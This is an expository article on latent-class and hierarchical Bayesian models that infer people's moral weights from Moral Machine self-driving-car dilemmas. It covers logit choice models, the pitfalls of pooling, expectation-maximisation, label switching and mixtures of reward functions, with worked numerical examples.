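# Latent-class and hierarchical Bayesian models of how people weigh moral considerations

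## What can a set of dilemma choices say about a person's moral priorities?

People who face the same moral dilemma often choose differently. Some of the disagreement is carelessness or chance, but much of it seems to come from how much importance, or weight, people give to considerations they all recognise. One person would almost always save a child, another looks first at how many people survive, and a third has little sympathy for a pedestrian who ignored a red light. Latent-class models and hierarchical Bayesian models are statistical models that infer these differences from records of choices. A latent-class model sorts people into a few types and gives everyone in a type the same weights. A hierarchical Bayesian model gives each person their own weights and assumes that the weights in a group scatter around a common mean.

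Both families of models need data from many people who each make several choices, in dilemmas that vary enough to separate the effect of one consideration from that of another. The Moral Machine is a very large dataset of this kind.

### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car should do in an accident it cannot avoid. The car's brakes have failed, and it can either stay on course or swerve. There are two groups of one to five characters, and each option kills one group and spares the other. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer. They cannot abstain or call the two outcomes equally bad, so even someone who is indifferent has to pick one.

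There are twenty kinds of character. Men and women appear in ordinary, elderly, large, athletic, executive and doctor versions, and alongside them come a boy, a girl, a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session consists of thirteen dilemmas. Twelve of them are built around six contrasts, two dilemmas for each: female against male, young against old, fit against large, higher against lower social status, humans against pets, and more characters against fewer. The thirteenth is entirely random. On top of the contrast, the site varies three circumstances in each of the twelve:

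- which group dies if the car does nothing,
- whether a group sits in the car or walks on the crossing,
- whether the pedestrians have a green light, a red light or no light at all.

This makes about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anybody sees the same one twice.

The site opened in June 2016, and Awad and colleagues analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Because the site randomises so much at once, even simple averages are informative. Visitors spared young characters with a probability 0.49 higher than elderly ones, so in a straight choice between the two, the young survived about three times in four. The average would be the same whether nearly everyone occasionally chose the elderly or a fixed minority always did.

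Almost half a million visitors filled in a survey, and Awad and colleagues split them by age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. Every subgroup leaned the same way on all nine factors, but a subgroup's average can hide a minority with opposite priorities, just as a world average can. Country averages differ more, enough for Awad and colleagues to group the countries into three clusters, but they can hide such minorities too. The place to look for these visitors, if they exist, is in their individual choices.

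### From an outcome to a probability

To infer moral priorities from choices, a model needs a numerical description of each outcome. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) begin with a list of 24 entries that count the characters an outcome spares and record circumstances such as crossing on red. They then translate this list into 18 more abstract features, which form the outcome's feature vector. For example, a female doctor adds one to the count for "female" and one to the count for "doctor". In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) instead keep a separate feature for each of the twenty characters and add the group's relation to the car, the legality of its crossing and a total head count, for 23 features in all. The choice of features limits which priorities a model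 can find.

Each feature then gets a moral weight, a number for how strongly it pushes a person's choice. The utility of an outcome is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight:

utility = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_D x_D

Here x₁ to x_D are the D features and w₁ to w_D the weights. People don't always pick the option with the higher utility, so Kim and colleagues turn the difference in utility into a probability with an S-shaped curve:

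P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U)), where U = utility of swerving − utility of staying

This is the logit choice model. When the two utilities are equal, the probability of swerving is 0.5, and each extra unit of U multiplies the odds of swerving by e, about 2.7. Noothigattu and colleagues instead use a probit model, which replaces the logit curve with the cumulative normal curve, which has a very similar shape.

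Awad and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dilemma about a car. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers: a man, a woman and a boy. The weights below are invented to represent a person who favours the young and somewhat disapproves of jaywalking.

| Feature of those spared | Weight | Count if the car swerves | Count if it stays |
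|---|---|---|---|
| Human being | +1.0 | 3 | 3 |
| Child | +0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Elderly | −0.4 | 3 | 0 |
| Crossing on red | −0.3 | 3 | 0 |
| Passenger | −0.2 | 0 | 3 |
| **Utility** | | **0.9** | **3.2** |

Swerving spares the pedestrians and has a utility of 3.0 − 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.9. Staying spares the passengers and has a utility of 3.0 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 3.2. The difference, U, is −2.3, so the probability of swerving is 1 / (1 + e^2.3), or about 0.09. A second person has the same weights except that they defer to age, with −0.8 on children and +0.4 on the elderly. For them, swerving has a utility of 3.3 and staying 1.6, so the probability of swerving is about 0.85.

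Two limits of this calculation also apply when researchers fit such a model to real data. First, three people survive either way, so the weight on human beings cancels, and the dilemma gives no evidence about how much either person cares about the number of people saved. A record of choices is informative only about the trade-offs it contains. Second, if the first person's weights were all twice as large, the probability of swerving would drop from 0.09 to 0.01, although the person's relative priorities would be unchanged. Large weights therefore reflect both strong concerns and high choice consistency (how reliably a person chooses the option their own weights favour), and choices alone do not separate the two.

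### A choice as a demonstration

Researchers in reward learning use the same formula to help robots infer what people value from what they do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that many kinds of behaviour can serve as evidence in the same way, because each amounts to picking one option from a set. In their model, the probability of picking an option is proportional to e^(β × reward), where β represents how rational the person is. Somebody who shows a robot the way around a rug implicitly picks one path out of all possible paths, while somebody who compares two paths picks one of the two. For two options, the formula reduces to the logit curve above, with β as the choice consistency.

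A Moral Machine answer can be treated as a demonstration with one step, although Jeon and colleagues list demonstrations and comparisons as separate kinds of feedback, and the answer looks more like a comparison. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) models a demonstration as a series of steps, each a choice of one action in one situation, with a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Clicking "swerve" is one such step. This is why the chooser is called a demonstrator, meaning a person or system whose observed choices are evidence of what they value. The definition includes systems because some choosers are machines. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, reports how language models answered 10,000 generated Moral Machine-style dilemmas.

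The reward-learning view can also be pictured geometrically, with each possible set of weights as a point in a space that has one dimension per feature. Jeon and colleagues note that a single comparison by a perfectly consistent demonstrator divides this space in two and rules out one half. Real demonstrators make mistakes, so an answer only makes one half less probable. Thirteen answers in a space of 18 or 23 dimensions therefore leave many different sets of weights plausible.

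### Four ways to treat differences between people

Everything so far concerns one demonstrator. When there are many, the modeller has to decide how their weights relate to one another, and there are broadly four ways to do this.

The simplest model is a pooled one, which fits one set of weights to everybody's choices. With 23 features, it has 23 weights, and millions of answers make the estimates very precise. But it assumes that people differ only by chance.

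At the opposite extreme, each demonstrator gets separate weights, fitted only to their own answers. Noothigattu and colleagues did this for 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors, then averaged the results into a single set of weights for an automated decision system. They had 18.3 million answers, about 14 per person, from which to estimate some 30 million weights. When a person gives fewer answers than there are features, some set of weights will usually reproduce every answer, and multiplying those weights by ten improves the fit further, so the person's answers alone do not determine a finite best estimate. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few. In their simulations, which had only ten features, weights learned from 30 comparisons per voter led to the right collective decision in 84.3% of test cases, and weights learned from 100 did so in 92.4%. They expect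 much of the individual error to cancel in the average. That may be true for collective decisions, but averaging does not make the estimates of each individual's weights more accurate.

A latent-class or mixture model lies between these extremes, with a few types that each have their own weights. Three types with 23 features need 69 weights and the types' shares of the population, which is hardly more than a pooled model needs. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) apply the idea to language models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They repeatedly asked seven models which of two people from a set of 50 Moral Machine characters should be sacrificed. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive and the executive rather than an old woman, yet it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.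 No single ranking with independent random error can produce such a cycle, but a mixture of several rankings can, even if each ranking is perfectly consistent. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors or comparisons along several dimensions could also cause a cycle, so it doesn't prove that there is a mixture. Their mixture model draws a type afresh for every comparison, whereas a latent-class model of people would normally keep each person in the same type throughout.

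The remaining option is a hierarchical model, such as Kim and colleagues', which gives each person their own weights and treats those weights as draws from a group distribution estimated at the same time. The estimates for someone who gave only a few answers therefore also use information from everybody else's answers. This approach treats differences between people as a matter of degree, while a latent-class model treats them as differences of kind. Which description fits moral choices better is a difficult empirical question.

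### What goes wrong when everybody is pooled

A pooled model can misrepresent people whose priorities differ. Suppose that the only consideration is whether to spare a young person or an old one, and that 60% of people have a weight of +2 on sparing the young while the other 40% have a weight of −2. On the logit curve, the majority spare the young with probability 0.88 and the minority with probability 0.12. The overall rate is 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12, or about 0.58. To match this rate with a single weight, a pooled model needs a weight of about +0.31.

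The pooled weight doesn't match anyone in this population. Everyone has a firm view and acts on it 88% of the time, but the pooled weight is what we would expect from near-indifferent people who slightly favour the young. It also differs from the average of their weights, which is +0.4, because the logit curve flattens at both ends, so strong views move the choice rate by less than their strength would suggest. If the minority held a stronger view, with a weight of −6, the average weight would fall to −1.2, firmly in favour of the old. The rate at which people spare the young would fall only from 0.58 to 0.53, and the pooled weight would still be positive. Anyone who read it as society's average concern would get the direction wrong.

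Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study the Bradley-Terry model, which is the logit choice model with a free utility score for each option. They prove that when the model is fitted to comparisons from people with different preferences, the scores rank the options by Borda count, the average probability that an option wins against the others. Borda count is better known as a voting rule in which a candidate earns points for every rival ranked below. The result holds because, at the best fit, each option's predicted total of wins matches its observed total, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. A higher score always means a higher predicted total, so the scores must be in the same order as the win rates.

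Borda count is an odd summary of moral opinion because its ranking of two characters can depend on who else is in the set. Suppose 60% of people would save a girl before a doctor and a doctor before an executive, while 40% would save the doctor first, then the executive, then the girl. The girl wins 60% of her comparisons on average and the doctor wins 70%, because everybody puts the doctor above the executive. The pooled fit therefore ranks the doctor first, although most people would save the girl first. If the executive were not in the study, the girl would rank above the doctor.

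The theorem does not strictly apply to the Moral Machine. It assumes that every pair of options is equally likely to come up and that each option has its own unrestricted score, whereas the Moral Machine selects its pairs by design and models of moral weights tie the scores together through shared features. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that pooling is not always harmful. The pooled ranking agrees with the ranking by average utility when hidden differences act like independent noise with the same distribution for every option and a further mild condition holds. Moral disagreement is unlikely to act like independent noise, since people who disagree about how much weight to give the young will disagree about all the young characters at once.

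More data of the same kind would not solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when the records leave out the source of the differences, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited comparisons. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* by using response times to measure how strongly people feel. Under their model of decision-making, this recovers the average if everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. The Moral Machine records response times, but Kim and colleagues had to discard those above two minutes because visitors could leave partway through a dilemma.

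A more ordinary remedy is to keep track of who gave which answer. The example with weights of +2 and −2 can be extended to two age dilemmas per person, the number in a Moral Machine session, ignoring for simplicity that the two would differ in other respects. If everybody had a weight of +0.31, a person's two answers would agree 51% of the time, barely more than chance. In the divided population they agree 79% of the time. The pooled choice rate is 0.58 in both cases, so only the agreement between each person's answers distinguishes the two populations.

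## How does a latent-class model sort people by their moral weights?

A latent-class model uses the agreement among each person's answers. Researchers don't know beforehand what weights each type has or who belongs to which type, so they infer both from people's choices.

### The probability of one person's answers

Suppose there are K types and person n has answered T dilemmas. If n belongs to type k, the logit choice model with that type's weights gives the probability of each answer, and the probability of the whole record is the product:

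L_n(w_k) = P(y_n1 | w_k) × P(y_n2 | w_k) × … × P(y_nT | w_k)

Here y_n1 to y_nT are the options that person n chose in dilemmas 1 to T, and w_k is type k's list of moral weights, one per feature. Since n's type is unknown, the model averages over the possibilities:

P(y_n) = π₁L_n(w₁) + π₂L_n(w₂) + … + π_K L_n(w_K)

The type share π_k is the fraction of people who belong to type k, and the K shares add up to 1. In *EM algorithms for nonparametric estimation of mixing distributions*, Train (2008) sets out the model in this form for repeated choices of any kind and applies it to households choosing between alternative-fuelled vehicles. The likelihood is the product of P(y_n) over everyone in the data, and the usual estimates are the shares and weights that maximize it.

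The product in the first formula relies on the strong assumption that once we know a person's type, their first answer doesn't help us predict their second. When we don't know the type, the answers are related, because someone who has just saved the young is more likely to belong to a type that usually does. The shared type is the model's only explanation for such agreement, so if people within a type differ in how much they care about the young, we can capture this only by adding another type.

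Older, simpler latent-class models have no moral weights. *Bayesian Latent Class Models and Handling of Label Switching*, a case study from the makers of the statistical software Stan, gives each class its own probability of a positive response to each item on a questionnaire. That works when everybody answers the same twenty questions. But with 26 million possible dilemmas, most of them seen by hardly anyone, researchers can't estimate a separate probability for each. Moral weights solve this problem by letting the model use what a class does in one dilemma to predict what it will do in others with some of the same features.

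### Working out a membership probability

Suppose every dilemma sets a larger group against a smaller one and is otherwise balanced. Type A spares the larger group with probability 0.9 and type B with probability 0.4, which correspond to weights of about +2.2 and −0.4 on the larger group. Type A makes up 60% of the population and type B 40%. Someone answers six dilemmas and spares the larger group in five of them.

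A type A person produces such a record with probability 0.9⁵ × 0.1 = 0.05905, and a type B person with probability 0.4⁵ × 0.6 = 0.00614. (These are the probabilities of five such choices and one exception in a particular order. Counting all six possible orders would multiply both numbers by six and change nothing.) Type A is also more common, so we multiply by the shares and get 0.03543 for A and 0.00246 for B. The membership probability for type A is its part of the total:

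0.03543 / (0.03543 + 0.00246) ≈ 0.935, or about 0.94

For any number of types, Bayes' rule gives the probability that person n belongs to type k as π_k L_n(w_k) / P(y_n), which is that type's term divided by the sum of the terms for all types.

Each answer's contribution may be easier to see in odds. Before any answers, the odds on type A are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Each choice in favour of the larger group multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and each exception divides them by 0.6/0.1 = 6. One exception therefore outweighs two ordinary answers, and a person who spares the larger group in only four of six choices has a 0.52 probability of belonging to type A.

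The 0.94 depends on the shares and weights being right and the list of types being complete. A person whose priorities match neither type still receives two membership probabilities that add up to 1. A high probability means that one type fits the person's answers much better than the other, but both may fit poorly.

### Expectation-maximisation

In real data, we don't know the shares or the weights. If we knew everyone's type, we could estimate the weights by fitting an ordinary logit model to each group, but the formula above gives membership probabilities only once we know the shares and weights. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for problems with missing data, treats the type memberships as the missing data and alternates between estimating them and estimating the shares and weights. Train's version works as follows.

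1. Choose starting values. Train starts with equal shares, divides the sample into K arbitrary parts and fits a logit model to each part to get K different sets of weights.
2. Compute every person's membership probability for every type, using the current shares and weights. This is the expectation step.
3. Set each type's share to the average of its membership probabilities.
4. Refit the weights by running K logit models, one per type. Each model uses everybody's choices, but a person's choices count only in proportion to their membership probability for that type. Steps 3 and 4 together are the maximisation step.
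5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the values hardly change.

All of a person's answers count equally in fitting a given type's logit model, because membership probabilities are assigned to each person rather than to each answer. If someone has a 0.94 probability of belonging to type A and a 0.06 probability of belonging to type B, each of their answers counts as 0.94 of an answer in estimating A's weights and 0.06 of an answer in estimating B's.

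One round of this can be done by hand. Suppose five people have each answered six of the dilemmas above, and the starting values are the shares and probabilities from the example.

| Choices for the larger group | Membership probability, type A | Membership probability, type B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 5 of 6 | 0.935 | 0.065 |
| 4 of 6 | 0.516 | 0.484 |
| 3 of 6 | 0.073 | 0.927 |
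| 2 of 6 | 0.006 | 0.994 |

The type A column adds up to 2.53 people, so the new share of type A is 2.53/5, or 0.51. These 2.53 people account for 15.15 answers, of which 12.94 favour the larger group, so the new probability for type A is 0.85. The same calculation for type B gives 0.48. The new values make the thirty answers about 65% more probable than the old values did. The next round would start by recomputing the table.

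EM counts the person with four choices out of six as about half in each type. Assigning everyone to their most probable type would instead put this person entirely in type A, even though the probability of type A is only 52%. Keeping this uncertainty matters when most people have answered only a dozen questions.

Train developed the method partly because general-purpose optimisers struggle with many types, and earlier applications often stopped at two or three. With nearly 10,000 choices and seven features, a standard statistics package fitted a model with 20 types in under half an hour. The model had 159 parameters, made up of 140 weights and 19 free shares. Enough types can approximate any distribution of weights, even a smooth one. Train used the 20 types as such an approximation and didn't claim that there are 20 kinds of car buyer. A good fit with several types is therefore weak evidence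 that people fall into that many kinds.

EM may also stop at a local maximum, where no small change improves the likelihood but a better solution exists elsewhere. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) points out that the algorithm is deterministic, so the same starting values always lead to the same estimates. Repeating a run therefore helps check for a better solution only if the starting values change. In the worst case, all types start with identical weights. Every person's membership probabilities then equal the shares, so every type's logit model is the same and the types stay identical however long the algorithm runs.

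A subtler failure occurs when two types start with weights close to those of the same group of people. The model may then split that group between them and use a third type to cover two groups that really differ, giving it weights that describe neither. The standard precaution is to try many starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. It also helps to count how many runs reach that solution, because a best result that turned up once in fifty attempts may not be the best there is. Train also warns that EM can move very slowly near the end, so small changes may be mistaken for convergence.

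### The Bayesian version

EM gives one set of shares and weights. A Bayesian analysis instead describes how plausible every possible set is, given the data and a prior distribution that represents how plausible each set was before seeing the data.

The shares must add up to 1, so their prior is usually a Dirichlet distribution. Bland's *Mixture models*, a tutorial chapter on fitting these models to economic experiments, uses three types and a Dirichlet prior that makes all divisions of the population equally plausible, so each share averages one third. A normal distribution centred on zero is a common prior for the moral weights. It keeps the weights of a small type from growing without limit, as they can when each person's weights are estimated separately.

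One way to fit the model is by repeated random sampling. In each round, the computer randomly assigns every person to a type using their current membership probabilities, draws new shares for the types based on the group sizes, and then draws new weights for each type based on its current members' answers. After thousands of rounds, the fraction of rounds in which a person was assigned to type A estimates their probability of belonging to it. Unlike the single calculation above, this estimate accounts for uncertainty in the weights and shares.

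Stan, the program that Bland uses, can't sample categories such as a person's type. Bland's code therefore sums the probabilities over the types for each person, as in the formula for P(y_n), and samples only the shares and the other continuous parameters. The membership probabilities can be calculated afterwards. Chawla and colleagues do the same with their mixture model of language-model preferences. They run four separate chains of samples and accept a fit only if the chains agree and the sampler reports no numerical problems. Several of their fits did not meet this condition.

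### Label switching

The names of the types are arbitrary. If we swap "A" and "B" everywhere, along with their shares and weights, the model makes the same predictions and fits equally well. K types can be labelled in K! ways, so three types give 6 equivalent solutions and five give 120. Egidi, Pappadà and colleagues (2015), in *Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units*, regard this as a minor problem at most for maximum likelihood, since all the equivalent solutions lead to the same conclusions. But "type 1" in one run of EM may be "type 3" in the next, so anyone comparing runs has to match the types by their weights.

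In a Bayesian analysis the problem is worse, because the sampler can switch the labels during a run. Suppose that for half the run the first type has a share of 0.6 and spares the larger group with probability 0.9, and for the other half it has a share of 0.4 and a probability of 0.4. Averaging over the run gives both types a share of 0.5 and a probability of 0.65, which matches neither type and hides the difference between them. The Stan user's guide notes that with two components the average share will always be one half, whatever the data are. Predictions are unaffected because they don't depend on the labels. In this example, 70% of all choices favour the larger group throughout the run.

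The usual remedy is to relabel the samples before averaging them. Papastamoulis (2015), in *label.switching*, collects eight algorithms that do this after a run has finished. Chawla and colleagues used another, the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one pairing between the components in different samples. *Folded Transport MCMC* (2026) argues that relabelling comes too late, because the sampler must still travel between all K! copies of the solution and nothing guarantees that it has done so properly. For moral types, failing to visit every copy seems less worrying than it sounds, because the copies all contain the same information and a sampler that stays in one can still describe the types correctly. The more serious risk is that a sampler unable to move between copies may also miss a solution that differs in substance.

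### One type per person, or a new type for every comparison

The model so far draws a type once for each person. Another kind of mixture draws one afresh for every comparison, so that the same person can answer as a type A in one dilemma and as a type B in the next. Bland calls the first kind dichotomous and the second a toolbox model, since people seem to reach for a different tool each time. The two log-likelihoods look very similar:

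person-level: Σ_n log [ Σ_k π_k Π_t P(y_nt | w_k) ]

comparison-level: Σ_n Σ_t log [ Σ_k π_k P(y_nt | w_k) ]

Here Σ means a sum and Π a product over the index below it. The person-level formula multiplies the probabilities of all of a person's answers within each type, then averages over types. The comparison-level formula averages over types separately for each answer, so it doesn't matter who gave which answer. A share of 0.6 therefore means 60% of people in the person-level model but 60% of decisions in the comparison-level model.

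In the example with types A and B, the larger group survives in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70% of all choices under both models. If types belong to people, about 32% of people spare the larger group six times out of six. If each comparison gets a new draw, everyone has the same probabilities and only 0.7⁶, or 12%, do so. Here the comparison-level mixture makes the same predictions as a single type with a probability of 0.7. Its components can be detected only when the data contain several kinds of comparison and the win rates form patterns that one set of weights can't reproduce, such as the cycles that Chawla and colleagues found.

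Bland fits both versions to an experiment in which 142 participants divided money between themselves and somebody else in eight tasks, which varied the number of tokens and what a token was worth to each of the two. Both versions include three types: people who care only about their own payoff, people who maximise the total, and people who maximise the smaller of the two payoffs. The estimated shares are similar, at 45%, 15% and 39% of participants in the person-level model and 44%, 15% and 41% of decisions in the comparison-level model. The two models have the same parameters and priors, but the person-level model fits much better. Its average log posterior, a measure of how well a model accounts for the data given its priors, is about −2,335, compared with −2,667 for the other. This suggests that participants mostly stuck to one way of dividing the money. But any lasting difference between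 participants would favour the person-level model, so its better fit doesn't show that these three types are the right ones.

Only a person-level mixture describes types of people. Chawla and colleagues use a comparison-level mixture, which is reasonable for a language model that answers each prompt separately. They fit the same model to human answers from the Moral Machine, after adding up the votes for each pair of characters, and the resulting shares are shares of comparisons. A component with a share of a quarter could represent a quarter of visitors who always decide that way, or all visitors deciding that way a quarter of the time. We can't tell which from the vote totals.

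Other models fall between the person-level and comparison-level models. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) lets the type change over time according to a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next type depends on the current one. If the type never changes, this becomes the person-level model. If the next type is instead drawn according to the type shares, regardless of the current type, it becomes the comparison-level model. An intermediate version could describe a visitor who begins by weighing every detail and ends by considering only the number of people.

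### Who belongs to which type, and who isn't paying attention

The type shares can depend on what else we know about a person. *Gaussian Process Latent Class Choice Models* (2021) sets out the standard form, in which each type has a score that adds up a person's characteristics, each multiplied by a coefficient. A logit formula turns the scores into shares:

π_k(z_n) = e^(γ_k · z_n) / Σ_j e^(γ_j · z_n)

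The list z_n contains a constant and characteristics of person n, such as age or country, and γ_k contains type k's coefficients. One type's coefficients are set to zero because only differences between the scores matter. *Evaluating Electric Micro-Mobility Related Mode Choice Stated Preferences* (2025), a study of transport choices, uses age and gender in this way. When the model includes these characteristics, step 3 of EM fits a small logit instead of taking a simple average.

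Suppose the probability of belonging to type A is 0.6 at age 40, as before, and its log odds fall by 0.03 with each year of age. The share of type A is then 0.73 among 20-year-olds and 0.45 among 60-year-olds. A person who spares the larger group in five of six choices belongs to type A with probability 0.96 at age 20 and 0.89 at age 60. The model therefore assigns slightly different probabilities to people with identical answers, which may be uncomfortable if the purpose is to describe an individual. Age affects the result more when a person has given fewer answers.

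Predictors of this kind change the share of people in each type but not the type's moral weights. If country is a predictor, the model assumes that a French and a Japanese visitor of type A have the same moral weights, and that the two countries differ only in the share of people in each type. Researchers can check this assumption by fitting the model separately in each country and comparing the types.

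Some answers reflect no priorities at all, because the person is indifferent or just clicking through. Chawla and colleagues add a random-choice component to allow for this. With probability α the chooser tosses a fair coin, and otherwise the logit model applies:

P(first option) = α/2 + (1 − α) × logit probability

They introduced it because language models often decline to choose or state that they are picking at random, but it works equally well for inattentive people. With α = 0.1, someone whose type would spare the larger group with probability 0.99 spares it with probability 0.94. The opposite answer becomes six times as likely, so a single slip no longer rules a person out of a type they otherwise fit.

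Small weights also make choices look random, so they can be hard to distinguish from random choice. The difference shows in dilemmas where one outcome is better in many respects. Even if each concern has a small weight, together they can bring the probability of choosing that outcome close to 1. If people sometimes choose at random, that probability has a lower limit, 0.9 when α is 0.2, no matter how strongly the concerns favor the outcome. When Chawla and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, it could not recover the true components once random choice dominated.

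Chawla and colleagues draw the coin tosses separately for each comparison, which represents someone who is occasionally distracted. People who never pay attention are better represented by a separate type whose weights are all zero. Without one, the model assigns them to whichever type fits least badly. In the table above, a person with three choices out of six belongs to type B with probability 0.93, although someone tossing coins could easily produce the same record. If we set aside 10% of the population for a random type and reduce the other two in proportion, the probability of type B falls to 0.72 and the random type gets 0.23. Separating these two types further would require dilemmas in which type B has strong preferences.

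### Longer behaviour

The likelihood needs only a probability for each person's behaviour under each type, so the behaviour doesn't have to consist of separate choices. In inverse reinforcement learning, the demonstrator produces a trajectory, a sequence of situations and actions, and the researcher infers the rewards that would explain it. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, combined this with EM and began the work on mixtures of reward functions. They assume that each unlabelled trajectory follows one of K "intentions", which are sets of reward weights, much like the types here.

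To get the probability of a trajectory, they first compute a value Q_k(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. It includes the immediate reward under intention k and the discounted rewards that can be expected afterwards. The probability of the action is then

P(a | s, w_k) = e^(βQ_k(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(βQ_k(s, b))

where β represents choice consistency and the sum runs over all available actions b. Multiplying over the steps gives the probability of the whole trajectory, which takes the place of L_n(w_k). The rest of EM stays the same, except that step 4 now solves K inverse reinforcement learning problems instead of fitting K logit models. In a Moral Machine session, no answer affects which dilemmas come later, so the future part of Q is equal for both options and cancels. What remains is the logit choice model.

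Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the method on a five-by-five grid with puddles in the middle. One simulated expert avoided the puddles on the way to the goal, and another ignored them. From twelve unlabelled paths, five by the first expert and seven by the second, EM recovered both sets of preferences. The researchers had allowed for five clusters, and the three spare ones were copies. One of the second expert's paths was ambiguous, and after the first round EM gave it a probability of 0.3 of coming from the first expert. Someone who happens to walk around the puddles may or may not mind getting wet. Similarly, if a person has never had to choose between saving younger people and saving more people, we can't tell from their choices how they weigh the two.

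A second experiment used a simulated motorway. A human subject imitated four driving styles, including a "student" who avoids collisions and a "nasty" driver who collides with every car, neither of whom minds leaving the road. The computer then had to imitate a new student trajectory. It calculated the probability of each cluster, averaged the clusters' rewards weighted by those probabilities, and used the average to plan its driving. This earned clearly more of the student's reward than learning from the new trajectory alone or pooling all the earlier drivers.

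Averaging two types' moral weights can mislead, because a type's weights also grow with how consistently its members choose. The average therefore leans towards the more consistent type by more than its membership probability justifies.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues assign an intention to each trajectory, because the same driver may want to arrive safely one day and be in a hurry the next. One person may therefore appear in several clusters. To find types of people, the researcher has to multiply the probabilities of all of a person's trajectories under each type before averaging over the types.

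Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, replaced EM with a sampler that alternates between assigning trajectories to clusters and updating the clusters' rewards. Their Dirichlet process prior doesn't fix the number of clusters. A trajectory is more likely to join a larger cluster, and there is always some chance that it starts a new one. Their motorway test, with three simulated drivers, suggests how harmful local optima can be. EM set to the correct three clusters found only 2.2 on average, and acting on its inferred rewards lost 4.53 units of value compared with acting on the true ones. When EM was allowed six clusters, it found 3.1 and the loss fell to 0.89, although with a wide margin of error. Choi and Kim's sampler found between 3.1 and 3.3 clusters, depending on the prior for the rewards, and lost about 0.35. Treating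 each trajectory separately lost 0.52, so a badly fitted mixture can be much worse than no mixture, even if the number of types is right.

Later work has mostly tried to make such mixtures more reliable or more flexible. In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) cluster the trajectories by their features and start EM from those clusters, which helped it avoid poor local solutions in their tests. They also used their methods to identify driving styles in a large set of GPS records. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) learns the features with a neural network that all intentions share, and adds a separate reward model for each new intention it finds in the data.

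Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf took a different approach in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), which appeared in the same year as the EM method. They give every trajectory its own reward function instead of sorting trajectories into clusters. All the reward functions are drawn from a prior distribution that the demonstrators share.

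## How does a hierarchical Bayesian model combine personal and group weights?

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) propose in *Learning a commonsense moral theory* that children learn morality in much the same way. A child sees a few adults decide whom to help and whom to ignore, and has to work out how to treat people those adults have never met. In their model, the child infers how much weight each adult gives to a few abstract principles and, at the same time, the group norm around which those weights vary. Two of the three later worked with Kim on the Moral Machine model, which has the same structure.

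### Inferring a group's principles from a few people

In the model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, people care about other people's welfare as well as their own. Person i's utility from an outcome is

U_i = (1 − γ_i)R_i + γ_i Σ_j α_ij R_j

where R_i is i's own welfare, R_j is the welfare of another person j, and the sum runs over everybody except i. If γ_i is 0, person i is completely selfish. The number α_ij represents how much i cares about j in particular. People then choose among their options with probabilities proportional to e^(β × expected utility), as in the logit choice model.

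A society of 20 people has 380 values of α, and even someone who knew them all couldn't predict how anyone would treat a newcomer. The model therefore derives α from relationships, using six principles that concern oneself, kin, one's in-group, all people, individuals with whom one exchanges favours, and members of a wider cooperative community. Each principle has a weight, and α_ij is the sum of the weights of the principles that apply to i and j, plus a term for attachments that no principle explains. Suppose someone has a weight of 0.3 on kin, 0.1 on their in-group and 0.1 on all people. They value a sister from the same group at 0.5 and a stranger from elsewhere at 0.1. We can also use these weights to guess how they will treat a future cousin.

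People in the same group tend to have similar weights, so a hierarchical model draws each person's weights from a normal distribution around the group's average and rescales them to be positive and add up to 1. The learner has to infer the group's average and the individual weights together. It can therefore learn a good deal about the group from a handful of decisions by many different people, which helps it estimate the weights of people it has hardly observed.

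Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this on a simulated society of 20 people in two groups, each with one relative. The learner saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, mostly by its relative and members of its own group. It soon inferred the weights of people in its own group but remained quite unsure about the other group. It was also slower to discover who exchanged favours with whom, since such pairs were rare. There were no human participants, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe the normal distribution and other mathematical details as provisional. The simulations show that a learner with these assumptions could solve the problem, but not that children solve it this way.

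The rest of their theory concerns how learners choose their own values once they know other people's. Kim and colleagues use only the part about inference.

### From characters to abstract features

In the Moral Machine, features of the characters replace relationships between people. Kim and colleagues convert their list of 24 characters and circumstances into 18 features by means of a matrix A with 18 rows and 24 columns. An entry is 1 if the character in that column has the feature in that row, and 0 otherwise. If Θ is the list of 24 counts for an outcome, the feature vector is AΘ and the utility is

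u(Θ) = w · AΘ

If an outcome spares two old men and an old woman, for example, the feature vector has a 3 for "old".

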